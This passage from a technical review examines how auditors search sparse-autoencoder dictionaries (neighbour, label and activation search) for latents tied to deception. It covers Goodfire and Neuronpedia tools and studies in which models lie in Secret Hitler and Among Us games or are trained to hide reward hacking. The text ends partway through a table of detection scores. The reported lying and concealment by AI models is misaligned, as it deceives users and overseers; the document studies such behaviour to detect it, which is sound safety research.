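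They illustrate this with pets. Suppose that a model has three perpendicular directions for pet, cat and dog, and that text about a cat or a dog always activates the pet direction as well. The best latents then depend on how many the dictionary can spare:

| Latents available | What they represent | Cosine between the cat and dog latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pet, with a little cat and dog | no separate latents |
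| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 0.5 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 0 |

With two latents, each has length √2 before scaling and they share only the pet direction, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5. With three, the pet direction has its own latent, so the cat latent isn't a neighbour of the dog latent or the pet latent.

The researchers looked for this pattern in Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. They picked the latent that best detected words starting with "a", and did the same for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap". This gave 22 different latents, or 231 pairs. The median cosine between them was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. Random vectors of this length typically have cosines of about ±0.018, so the median pair in the larger dictionary was no more similar than two random vectors.

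Width may not be the cause, because the larger dictionary could also use 128 latents per text instead of 64. A related result suggests that this limit matters. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on 96% of test words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% at 2,048 latents and was back to 95% at 131,072. The dip and recovery disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest.

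The Llama cluster shows that related latents can still lie close together in a wide dictionary. Its large dictionary also has 131,072 latents, and the 24 it contributed all have cosines of at least 0.28 with one another. But the Llama researchers chose latents because they were close and then checked their meaning, which tests precision. The embedding study instead tests how much a neighbour search would miss, because it selected latents by meaning and then measured how close they were. Both results could hold in one dictionary, since the 24 latents nearest the seed could all be about disasters while hundreds of other disaster latents lie far from it.

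Peng and colleagues also apply their theory to Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz latents are close because both contain a direction for the region, and that the penalty on activations was too strong for the dictionary to represent that direction separately. If so, neighbour search works partly because of a flaw in the dictionary, and the search will become less useful as dictionaries improve. With a better dictionary, an auditor who starts from a latent for lies in business might not find the latent for lies in war or a general latent for lying.

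The researchers have tested the theory only on embedding models, and they suggest testing it next on activations inside language models. Leask and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-2, where latents in larger dictionaries looked more like mixtures. Differences in sparsity may explain the disagreement, since the GPT-2 dictionaries all had the same sparsity penalty, while larger embedding dictionaries could generally use more latents per text.

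Related latents can be active on the same text even when their directions are unrelated. Peng and colleagues used activations alone to find 114,762 pairs of a general and a more specific latent in their largest Gemini dictionary, some of which form a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. If related latents no longer have similar directions, an activation search could find some that a neighbour search misses.

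### Neighbours that never activate, and latents that don't exist

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* looked more closely at the near-copies in one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 262,000 latents. In every case the nearest neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not activate once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in the group are active on single digits or letters. The researchers have no firm explanation, but wonder whether several closely spaced latents began to cover one concept during training and some of them then died.

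Even 100 near-copies would be only 0.04% of a dictionary this size, so searches from most seeds will never find one. But in a small image-recognition model, a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour, perhaps because the penalty used there does little to prevent duplicates. Dead latents in general are a bigger problem, since they outnumber the live ones in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

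The opposite failure is a concept with no latent. For example, Templeton and colleagues found no latent for about 40% of London boroughs in the 34M dictionary. To look for each concept, they ran its name through the model, took the five most active latents on the last token, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically indicated the concept. This search would miss a borough latent that ranked sixth, so the true share of boroughs without one may be smaller.

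How often a concept appears in the training text largely determines whether it gets a latent. Across four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), a dictionary with N live latents was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least about once per N tokens. For the 34M dictionary, that threshold is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

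This matters for safety because some of the most worrying concepts, such as a model planning to sabotage its own evaluation, may be very rare in ordinary text. The model can still represent such a concept through several broader latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A neighbour search does not show that the specific latent is missing. In the small Llama dictionaries, for example, a search for Brexit would return historical movements.

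### Does a neighbourhood survive retraining?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents across such runs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their latents for a small Pythia model and 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. If the 24 neighbours from the large dictionary in the threats-to-humanity case were shared at the 30% rate, about seven would have a close counterpart after retraining.

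Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its counterpart in the other run had almost nothing in common with it. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialisation, and counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions were more often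 about word fragments. Latents for phrases and broader meanings tended to be stable, which is weak evidence that a cluster about wars and pandemics would be stable too.

The two studies used different models and criteria, and training length also affects such figures. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the share of latents with a match above 0.9 rose with training but reached only about 20% after 200 million activations. Even after ten billion tokens, about 8% of latents in the GPT-2 study were still unstable.

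None of these studies compares neighbour lists, and a list can change even when all its members have counterparts. Suppose two latents have a cosine of 0.28, like the least similar pair in the Llama cluster, and each has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart. If the two changes in direction are unrelated, the cosine between the counterparts is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.28, or about 0.14. If each latent had a cosine of 0.95 with its counterpart, the result would be about 0.25, so well-matched latents could keep most of their neighbours.

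Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one run, taken together, occupy nearly the same part of the activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. They suggest that each run divides up a shared region in its own way. By their measure, this region spans roughly 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so finding it again provides little evidence about the 20 latents nearest to a seed.

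The seed came from the dictionary that keeps the strongest activations, but its six nearest latents in the separately trained penalty dictionary had the same theme. For at least this one seed, the neighbours' theme stayed the same when the training method changed. The agreement is weaker evidence if both dictionaries started from the same random weights. A researcher could compare the 20 latents nearest to the same seed in each of the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries and measure how often the lists agree.

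### Allowing for the dictionary

A neighbour search should remove dead latents before ranking, because removing them afterwards shortens the list. The usual check is to run the dictionary on a large sample of text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead keeps a latent only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1, which requires no text. This check catches latents that collapsed during training, but could miss others that never activate.

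A latent that activates once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not activating in a sample of ten million, the size Anthropic used. Some apparently dead latents may therefore represent the rare concepts an auditor most wants to find. It makes sense to save dead latents near an important seed and test them on text written for that purpose.

Near-copies should count as one result, but the similarity threshold for merging them has to be high. Gerasimov and colleagues used 0.7 when they pooled latents from several runs. Within one list, that threshold would merge the Pythia latents for "the" and for possessives, which are almost never active together. A threshold of about 0.97, combined with a check that both latents are active on the same text, would merge duplicates and keep distinct latents separate.

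It also helps to repeat the search in a second dictionary from the same layer, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths. To check whether a result depends on the random seed, the second dictionary must start from a different seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries can't be used for this check, because the Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same seed. The searcher should also read the activating text again, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that a description of an unstable latent may not carry over to another run.

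A neighbour that appears in both dictionaries is less likely to be an accident of training. In GPT-2, stable latents also accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next token, so they are the better candidates for steering. But an auditor shouldn't discard the rest, because Paulo and Belrose found that the latents missing from every other run tended to be the least frequently active, and a latent for a rare kind of deception could easily be among them.

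## Neighbour lists in two public feature browsers

The website Neuronpedia and a now-closed interface from the interpretability company Goodfire have both let users search for a latent's neighbours without ranking decoder vectors themselves. Both have also offered label search and activation search, so a user could try all three on the same concept. Safety researchers have used dictionaries from both, for example in the Secret Agenda study of lying by language models. Goodfire also published the results of two neighbour searches, which anyone can score, although neither search is about safety.

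### Goodfire's search functions

Goodfire's programming reference, *Accessing Features*, lists separate functions for label search and neighbour search. Label search takes a written query and returns ten matches by default. The neighbour function takes a latent or a group of latents instead. It compares decoder vectors, according to Goodfire's tutorial *Advanced Functionality*.

Two functions search by activation. One, "inspect", ranks latents by how active they are in a given conversation. By default it counts the tokens on which each latent is active, but the user can rank by average, maximum or total activation instead. The choice matters to an auditor because a latent that is strongly active on only one token, just before a lie, would rank near the bottom by count but perhaps near the top by maximum.

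The other, "contrast", takes two sets of conversations and returns the latents that best distinguish them, five for each set by default. In Goodfire's example, both conversations open with the same greeting, but one reply is ordinary and the other is in a pirate's voice.

Another function, "rerank", reorders latents the user has already found by how well they fit a query. A user could fetch 100 neighbours of a deception latent and rerank them for "lying to the user", which would be much quicker than reading them all. But if the function relies on labels, it would give low ranks to the neighbours that a label search would miss.

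Label search can return superficial matches too. In the tutorial, Goodfire searched the feature labels for Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, for "talk like a pirate". Of the five results, three are about pirates and a fourth is about rum, often in connection with pirates. The fifth is active when it's the model's turn to speak as an expert, so it shares only role-play with the query.

### Ten neighbours of a whale latent

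To demonstrate the neighbour function, Goodfire searched the same model's labels for "animals such as whales", took the top result as the seed and retrieved its neighbours. The table paraphrases the neighbours' labels and scores them by two criteria. The stricter criterion accepts only animals and their habitats, and the looser accepts anything to do with the sea or other water.

| Rank | Subject of the neighbour's label | Animals and habitats | Sea or other water |
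|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coral reefs and marine ecosystems | yes | yes |
| 2 | Elephants | yes | no |
| 3 | Naval warfare and types of ship | no | yes |
| 4 | Swimming equipment and activities for children | no | yes |
| 5 | Shipping terms in languages other than English | no | yes |
| 6 | Watching wildlife outdoors | yes | no |
| 7 | Violent natural events, especially involving water | no | yes |
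| 8 | The model starting to give substantive information | no | no |
| 9 | Seafood and restaurants | no | yes |
| 10 | Seas and oceans | yes | yes |

Precision at 10 is 40% for animals and habitats and 70% for water. The water figure drops to 50% if the swimming and natural-event latents don't count as marine. Precision is 90% if either animals or water counts as a match, and zero if only other latents about whales or dolphins count. For the first five neighbours alone, precision is still 40% for animals but rises to 80% for water.

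Most of these neighbours relate to where whales live, as the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet related to San Francisco. Elephants are an exception, perhaps because they are also large, intelligent mammals. If deception latents follow the same pattern, their neighbours might be about settings where deception occurs, such as wars, courtrooms and unhappy marriages, more often than about other kinds of deceit. Two examples are weak evidence for a pattern, but an auditor could check it quickly.

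The eighth neighbour has no obvious connection with whales. The whale latent might often be active when the model answers questions about animals, in which case its decoder vector could include a component for giving answers. The label could also be wrong, or the match could be so weak that it needs no explanation. Goodfire printed the labels without the cosines, so a reader can't tell whether the eighth neighbour is nearly as close as the first or barely above chance.

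The list also can't show whether the neighbour search found anything new, because Goodfire requested only one result from the label search, the seed. The next nine might have been other whale results, or might have included the reef and ocean results that the neighbour search returned. Requesting ten results would have settled this and given a unique yield.

### Starting from a group of latents

When the user supplies a group of latents, Goodfire's function averages their decoder vectors and returns the latents closest to the average. In the published example, the group combines the top five results of a label search for "the assistant should" with the top five for "foreign languages".

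Of the ten neighbours printed, six are about language, including translation, Korean text and English as a subject of study. Three are about countries or cultures: Indian and Chinese markets, classical Western civilisation, and the nationalities of notable people and companies. The remaining one is about the model helping with Python programming.

A searcher might mix two groups like this to find latents that combine both ideas. For example, an auditor might mix latents for deception with latents for the assistant's own replies to look for deception by the assistant. Only one of Goodfire's ten neighbours clearly combines the ideas of the two groups mixed here. It represents the model's turn to speak or translate in a language other than English.

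The geometry helps to explain the poor result. Suppose a group contains two perpendicular seeds, A and B, each of length one. Their average is at 45 degrees to both, so its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Now compare two candidates:

- A close relative of A, with a cosine of 0.8 with A and 0 with B, scores 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57.
- A vague latent, with a cosine of 0.5 with each seed, scores (0.5 + 0.5) × 0.71 = 0.71.

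The vague latent ranks above the close relative and level with the seeds. This is useful if the vague latent combines the two ideas. But it could just as well be a broad latent with a little of each, and then searching from the average has moved away from both groups. If the two seeds point in opposite directions, they cancel out and the average has no direction.

In Goodfire's example, the results lean heavily towards language, possibly because the language latents resemble one another more than the assistant latents do. Suppose that the five language latents have cosines of 0.5 with one another, the five assistant latents have cosines of 0.1, and the two groups are perpendicular. The sum of the language vectors then has length √(5 + 20 × 0.5), or 3.9, and the sum of the assistant vectors has length √(5 + 20 × 0.1), or 2.6. The average of all ten is therefore closer to the language group's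 direction, with a cosine of 0.83, than to the assistant group's, with a cosine of 0.56.

Averaging the two seeds helped in the earlier example about secrets in dialogue and letters because they shared a large secrecy component. A searcher can check for a shared component before averaging by computing the cosine similarity between each pair of seeds. If the similarities are low, it's safer to search from each seed separately and look for latents that appear on more than one list.

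Goodfire's library also included a three-dimensional map of a latent's 100 nearest neighbours. The map used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. The first three components set each latent's position, and the fourth set its colour. Clicking on a neighbour redrew the map around that latent, so a user could move through the dictionary step by step.

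Clicking from neighbour to neighbour can lead far from the seed latent. If latent A has a cosine of 0.5 with latent B, and B has a cosine of 0.5 with latent C, the cosine between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1. A user who starts at a whale latent may move to a seafood latent and then to a restaurant latent. Anyone who collects safety latents this way should therefore record each one's cosine with the original seed.

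### Removed latents and a closed service

Goodfire launched the interface as Ember in December 2024, with support for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire explained in a post on safety that it had removed latents associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before the release. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed latents.

For most users, a search for safety latents was therefore incomplete, and they had no easy way to see what was missing. If Goodfire had removed six of the ten closest neighbours of a deception latent, for example, the function would have returned the remaining four and six more distant latents. The list would have looked complete, and the filter would have partly caused its low precision. Goodfire doesn't say how many latents it removed.

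The interface is no longer available. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, reports that Goodfire deprecated its sparse autoencoder demo and programming interface in February 2026. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes the company's current platform, Silico, which is for designing and debugging models and is available on request. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is still on Neuronpedia, which added it in November 2025. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced steering, labels for the latents, and searches that run a user's text through the model.

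### Neuronpedia's searches

Neuronpedia users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors by automated label, which the site calls an explanation, or by running text through a model. According to a copy of the project's documentation on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, an explanation search for "cat" also returns latents labelled "feline", "tabby" or "animal". Users can search the whole site or only a release, a model or particular dictionaries, as on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-9B* page.

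Neuronpedia's example of searching by running text through a model uses a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Sorting the latents by their activity on the two words of the title brings a latent for the word "Great" to the top. An auditor might similarly sort by activity on only the words in which a character, or the model, tells a lie.

In April 2025 the site added a search by token, which shows the most active latents for each token in a passage but covers only one dictionary at a time. The site's founder explains in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) that users can hide latents that are active too often, such as one that responds to the beginning of every text.

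The filter can also hide useful latents. Lin had to loosen the filter to find a latent for words beginning with "z", because a general latent like this is active more often than a specific one for "zebra". All 427 words tested from a Scrabble list activated this latent. A strict filter might likewise remove a general latent for deception and leave only narrower ones.

Each latent's page has a neighbour search panel headed "Top Features by Cosine Similarity". The panel shows which dictionary the neighbours come from. The choice of dictionary matters because a user who starts from a secrecy latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents could find more specific versions of it in a wider dictionary from the same layer. Neuronpedia's server code also accepts any vector as the seed, so a user can search from the average of a group of latents, or from what remains of a neighbour after subtracting the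 component it shares with the original seed.

An early Neuronpedia post, written before the site had this panel, presented a UMAP view of the latents in GPT-2 small and mentioned a tool for finding similar latents only as an idea. Users could select latents on the map and save them as a list. These lists may be more useful to an auditor than the map. Neuronpedia's *Lists & Embed Lists* explains that one list can hold latents from different dictionaries and models, each with its own description. If the auditor uses each description to record which searches found that latent, the list will contain the data needed to calculate unique yield.

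### Searching for secrecy, lying and guilt

The eight latents below illustrate what label searches for three words could return. They are chosen examples, so they don't show where a real search would rank them or how many other latents it would find. Seven are from Google's Gemma 2 models and one is from Llama 3 8B.

| Query | Latent | Model and layer | Subject of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | 7613 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | secrecy and hidden information |
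| secrecy | 5665 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 17 | secrecy and deception in relationships |
| secrecy | 9497 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 27 | secrecy and hidden information |
| lying | 14515 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | dishonesty or lying |
| lying | 12748 | Gemma 2 9B (chat version), layer 20 | deception and misinformation |
| lying | 23610 | Llama 3 8B (chat version), layer 25 | falsehood or deception |
| guilt | 1459 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 11 | guilt and regret |
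| guilt | 14286 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | regret and remorse |

The eight latents come from eight different dictionaries. On the Gemma pages, the panel compares each latent only with others in its own dictionary, so readers can't use it to get from one of the eight to another. For example, the secrecy latent at layer 0 has almost the same Neuronpedia label as the one at layer 27 of the larger model. A label search can return both, but their decoder vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so their cosine similarity is undefined.

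Label search can cover many models and layers at once, while neighbour search explores one dictionary in more depth. A fair comparison would limit the label search to that same dictionary, because otherwise it would get credit for latents that the neighbour search could not find.

A label search that matches by meaning should also find latents whose labels use different words from the query. On Neuronpedia, the label of the second latent for guilt on the list is about regret and remorse but doesn't contain the word "guilt", and the Llama latent's label mentions falsehood and deception but not lying.

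Labels can also change. In its autumn 2025 update, Neuronpedia used a new method to replace or add labels for many Gemma latents. The chat model's deception latent now has three labels, written by different language models. One mentions misinformation and the other two mention misrepresentation. Repeating a label search may therefore give a different list, while a neighbour search of the same dictionary always gives the same ranking.

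A latent's page can also help in choosing a seed. It lists the words that the decoder vector promotes most when passed directly to the model's output, skipping the layers in between. For the lying latent at layer 31, Neuronpedia lists "lies", "lie", "lied", "lying" and the Spanish *mentira*. These words fit the label well, so the latent looks like a promising seed.

Even so, this latent was active on 0.54% of the roughly 3.1 million tokens in the site's sample. Ordinary text is unlikely to be about lying that often, so many of the weaker activations are probably about something else. Before relying on the label, users should test it by typing new text into the page, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes.

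For the guilt latent at layer 11, by contrast, Neuronpedia lists mainly fragments of computer code and foreign text. The label could still be right. The list is calculated without the later layers, which make up more than half of Gemma 2 2B's 26, so it may not reveal what the latent does. In such cases the neighbours could be a better check. If most of them are about apology, shame and blame, the label is probably right.

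The secrecy and deception latent at layer 17 is harder to judge. Neuronpedia lists "sees", "see", "notice" and "viewing" as the words it promotes most. It may be active where one person hides something and the next words are about whether another person sees it. Or it may be a latent for noticing things, labelled from a few examples about secrets. In either case, its decoder vector may be closer to those of latents for sight and attention than to those of latents for lying, so an auditor who chose this seed for its label could get a list of neighbours about looking at things.

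## Deception latents that stayed silent while a secrecy latent fired

Searching automated labels readily finds latents for deception, but these may not be active when a model deceives someone. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this by making language models lie in a game. Most of the deception latents they had picked stayed inactive, while one for secrecy was active. Neighbour search doesn't use labels, so it might have led from the deception latents to the secrecy latent if they point in similar directions. The researchers don't report whether they do, and some of their other evidence is weak.

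### A game in which lying wins

The game adapts Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The five players are three Liberals, one Fascist and the Fascist Leader, who wins by becoming president. The model receives an invented transcript of five rounds and learns that it is the Leader. In the sixth round, two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders. The model might win by lying and will probably lose if it tells the truth.

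All 38 models lied at least once. When the researchers replaced the political parties with snails and slugs, all six models they tried lied again. But Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials, and in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully told the other players it was aligned with the Liars.

The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so "at least once" is a weak standard. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, but only a 19% chance in two. The prompt also opens with an order to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this order rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. That limitation matters less for testing latents, which mainly requires the models to lie reliably.

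### Four silent latents and an active one

For the first test, the researchers searched the labels of Gemma Scope latents for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They tested the latents they found on lies from the game and on examples from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information.

Four latents were inactive in most of the examples. Their labels concern deception and betrayal (14971), falsehoods in political speech (1741), deception and manipulation (6442) and misinformation in the news (10248). Only latent 5665, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Claude 3 Sonnet, steering with a secrecy latent had led the model to plan a lie.

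DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation rates and no comparison with honest speeches from the same game. The prompt is full of secret loyalties and hidden roles, so the secrecy latent might be just as active when a real Liberal truthfully claims to be one. The latent isn't rare in ordinary text either. Neuronpedia has one with the same index and a matching label that is active on 0.456% of tokens in its sample of such text. If those activations were spread randomly across tokens, the latent would be active at least once in about 60% of 200-token passages and about 99% of 1,000-token passages.

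There is also some doubt about which latents the researchers tested. An index identifies a latent only within one dictionary, and the study doesn't give the layer. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, latent 14971 is about data tables, according to Neuronpedia. The latent that matches 5665 is in layer 17 of that model and the one that matches 6442 is in layer 16, so the two probably come from different dictionaries. The researchers also say they took their indexes from one set of dictionaries and used a version of the dictionaries for the chat model in later tests. If they kept the old indexes, they were checking unrelated latents, and their silence would mean nothing.

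Even if the latent is the right one, its label may be wrong. Neuronpedia gives three labels for the layer-16 latent 6442. One is about deception or manipulation, but two newer ones, by different language models, are about text that follows forms of the verb "to be". The words that the latent promotes most are largely fragments of code and foreign text, which support neither reading. A latent that fires on text after "is" and "was" should also have been active somewhere in a political speech, so the newer labels don't fully explain why this one stayed silent.

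The four latents' labels can be checked against the prompt, which introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and discusses lying at length. Latents for the topic of deception should be active on it. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't state whether they looked at the prompt, the speech or both. If the four latents were inactive on the prompt too, their labels are probably wrong.

### Turning latents up and down in Llama

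For the second test, the researchers used Goodfire's interface to steer Llama 3.3 70B in the snails and slugs game. They hand-picked more than 100 latents with labels about deception, lying, scheming, concealment and identity, and adjusted them between −1 (complete suppression) and +1 (the maximum). The model kept falsely claiming to be a snail, even with a latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either extreme. By contrast, adjusting a latent for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

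Suppressing a latent does nothing if it is already inactive, so the failed suppression may be weaker evidence against the deception latents than it looks. If Llama's deception latents were as inactive during the lies as Gemma's, suppression failed for that reason and adds no separate evidence. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report which of the latents were active. Raising a deception latent should produce more lying, but an increase is hard to detect in a model that already lies almost every time.

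The researchers also don't report how many times they repeated each setting. Without steering, models in Llama 3.3 70B's class lied in 90% to 100% of trials. Cutting that rate to 70% would have been a meaningful effect, but a single trial would still usually have ended in a lie.

An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally stopped the lying, but it also made the model much less coherent. Raising the activation of a latent for people who fall for deception or trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. That latent is safety-relevant in the sense that steering it can change whether the model lies, and searching the labels was enough to find it.

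The last and oddest exception is a latent labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations". Raising it produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Searching labels for deception would not find this latent. A neighbour search from a deception latent would probably miss it too, because its label suggests that its neighbours are about formal prose.

### Writing about lies and telling them

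A latent can be accurately labelled for deception and still be inactive when the model lies. Neuronpedia draws its examples for these Gemma latents from 36,864 passages of the Pile, a large collection of public text. Passages about lying in such a collection mostly describe someone else's lie, such as a character deceiving a friend or a witness giving false testimony in court. A latent that is active on these passages helps the model predict words such as "lied" and "betrayed".

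A model that lies about its role in a game has to keep track of its real role, work out that admitting it would lose the game, and then write what a Liberal would write. The sentence "I am a Liberal" uses the same words whether or not it is true. The model doesn't need the vocabulary of lying to write it, so a latent that supplies this vocabulary may not be needed.

The GPT-4 examples are even further from the act of lying, because Gemma was only reading another model's lies. If some latent is active whenever Gemma itself lies, its label will describe the text that activates it in the Pile. That label might be about confident denials or campaign speeches, so a search for labels about deception would miss it.

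The neighbours of a latent for text about lying may share its fault. Suppose that the model uses some direction a when it lies, and that the seed's direction s is perpendicular to it. A neighbour of length one, with cosine c to the seed, can be written as

n = c s + √(1 − c²) r

where r is a direction perpendicular to s. The neighbour's cosine with a therefore can't exceed √(1 − c²). This limit is 0.87 when c is 0.5, and 0.44 when c is 0.9. So the closest neighbours have the least room for the direction the auditor wants, and the ranking gives no preference to neighbours that use the room for lying rather than for courtrooms or fairy tales.

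The search is more likely to find latents for lying if the seed direction s overlaps with a, the direction for the act of lying. If the cosine between s and a is 0.3, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.7 to the seed has a component along s that contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the neighbour's cosine with a. Nobody knows the actual cosine between s and a in Gemma, but researchers could estimate it by comparing the deception latents with a direction that separates the model's own lies from its honest answers.

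### Would the deception latents have led to the secrecy latent?

A neighbour search could not have added latent 5665 to the unique yield, because the researchers had already found it through its label. The case is still a useful test of whether someone who had only the deception latents would have reached the secrecy latent by searching their neighbours.

That depends on a similarity that DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report and nobody seems to have published. Neuronpedia's panel can't compare 5665 with 6442 because 6442 is in another layer, but the layer-17 dictionary has other possible seeds. One is latent 13090, which Neuronpedia labels as about deception and the consequences of discovery. The words it promotes most include "reveal" and "disclose", while 5665 promotes "see" and "notice". The two word lists are related, but this is weak evidence about the cosine between the decoder vectors.

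Google DeepMind (2024) made the dictionaries free to download, so anyone can do the calculation:

1. Rank the live latents in the layer-17 dictionary by their cosine similarity to 13090 and note where 5665 comes.
2. Do the same from every other latent in the dictionary with a label about lying or deception.
3. Repeat the exercise with an equal number of randomly chosen seeds.

A cosine above about 0.09 would exceed the highest typically found between a seed and 16,384 random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, but rank matters more to someone reading a list of neighbours. A random latent has a 0.12% chance of being among the 20 nearest to a given seed, and about a 3.6% chance of appearing on at least one of 30 such lists. If latent 5665 appeared on several of the deception latents' lists, and far less often on the random seeds' lists, then searching the neighbours of deception latents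 would have found the secrecy latent.

A more practical use would be to start from 5665, since it was active, and check which of its neighbours are more active on lies than on honest speeches. But as with Claude's forgotten word, reading every active latent would answer the same question directly. The dictionary's filename gives an average of 77 active latents per token, so an auditor could read all those active where the model names its false party and discard the ones that are equally active when a real Liberal answers.

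### Forty-three latents for concealment

In 2026 an independent researcher ran this kind of comparison on a larger scale, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this aim. The researcher used a public dataset of 3,573 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt but one hides this aim and the other admits it. The researcher ran each response through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over its tokens, and passed the average through Goodfire's dictionary of 65,536 latents.

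With so many latents, testing each at a 5% chance of a false positive could flag more than 3,000 by luck. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00000076. The researcher counted 43 latents that passed.

The count of 43 is probably approximate. One of the five latents listed as passing has a p-value of 0.0000045, about six times the threshold. The write-up describes a test on pairs, but the published code treats the two sets of responses as unrelated. The code also counts differences in either direction, so some of the 43 could be more active on confessions.

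Only two of the latents have descriptions, and both are about evasion rather than lying. One is active on stock phrases in which the model describes itself as an AI, often to avoid a question. The other is active where the model praises the question and then moves on to generalities. An auditor who searched labels for "deception" would probably have missed both. Their neighbours might be latents for politeness and disclaimers rather than lies, but nobody has reported what those neighbours are.

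These differences call for caution because some also appeared when the same text was run through the original Llama, which had no training in concealment. The latent for praise still showed half the difference between the two sets that it had shown in the trained model. Another latent, which had separated the sets less reliably, showed a larger difference than in the trained model. These latents must therefore partly reflect how the two kinds of response are written. One of the 43, latent 33404, differed only in the trained model, which makes it the most interesting lead, though it has no published description.

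The published code also gives the model each response without the question, so the model reads finished text rather than deciding whether to conceal anything. Like a search that uses stories about liars, this search therefore doesn't observe the model deceiving, although its text is much closer to that behaviour.

The differences disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair are identical up to the response, so if the response makes up a fifth of the tokens, the average difference shrinks to a fifth, while variation between prompts adds noise. The code also cuts texts off at 512 tokens, which would have removed some responses entirely if the researcher kept that limit for whole conversations.

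Averaging activations before the encoder can hide a latent even within a response. Suppose a latent's value, before the encoder sets negative numbers to zero, is 5 on one token and −1 on the other 49. The latent is active on that one token, but the average is (5 − 49)/50 = −0.88, so the encoder returns zero for the averaged activations. An auditor looking for a latent that is active only at the moment of a lie should encode each token before averaging.

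Other activation searches have also picked up differences in content. DeLeeuw and colleagues compared Llama's responses to 149 prompts about insider trading, some of which led the model to trade while most led it to refuse. In an 8B version of Llama, the latents that best separated the trades from the refusals included ones for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation and code for executing trades, as one would expect when only one set of responses places orders. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports latents in one layer that are active almost exclusively under truthful instructions, and latents in another that are active almost exclusively under deceptive ones. These latents may be responding to the wording of the instructions.

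### Catching impostors

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, made their test harder by selecting latents on one kind of text and testing them on another. They took factual questions with true and false answers, told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and selected the latents from Goodfire's dictionary that differed most between the two conditions. They then tested these latents on a text version of the game Among Us, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting caught.

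The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen impostor turn ranks above a randomly chosen crewmate turn. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Subject of the latent's label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should be honest | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
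| The assistant explaining that it can't deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other latents linked to honesty | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or doubts about truthfulness | 0.182 |

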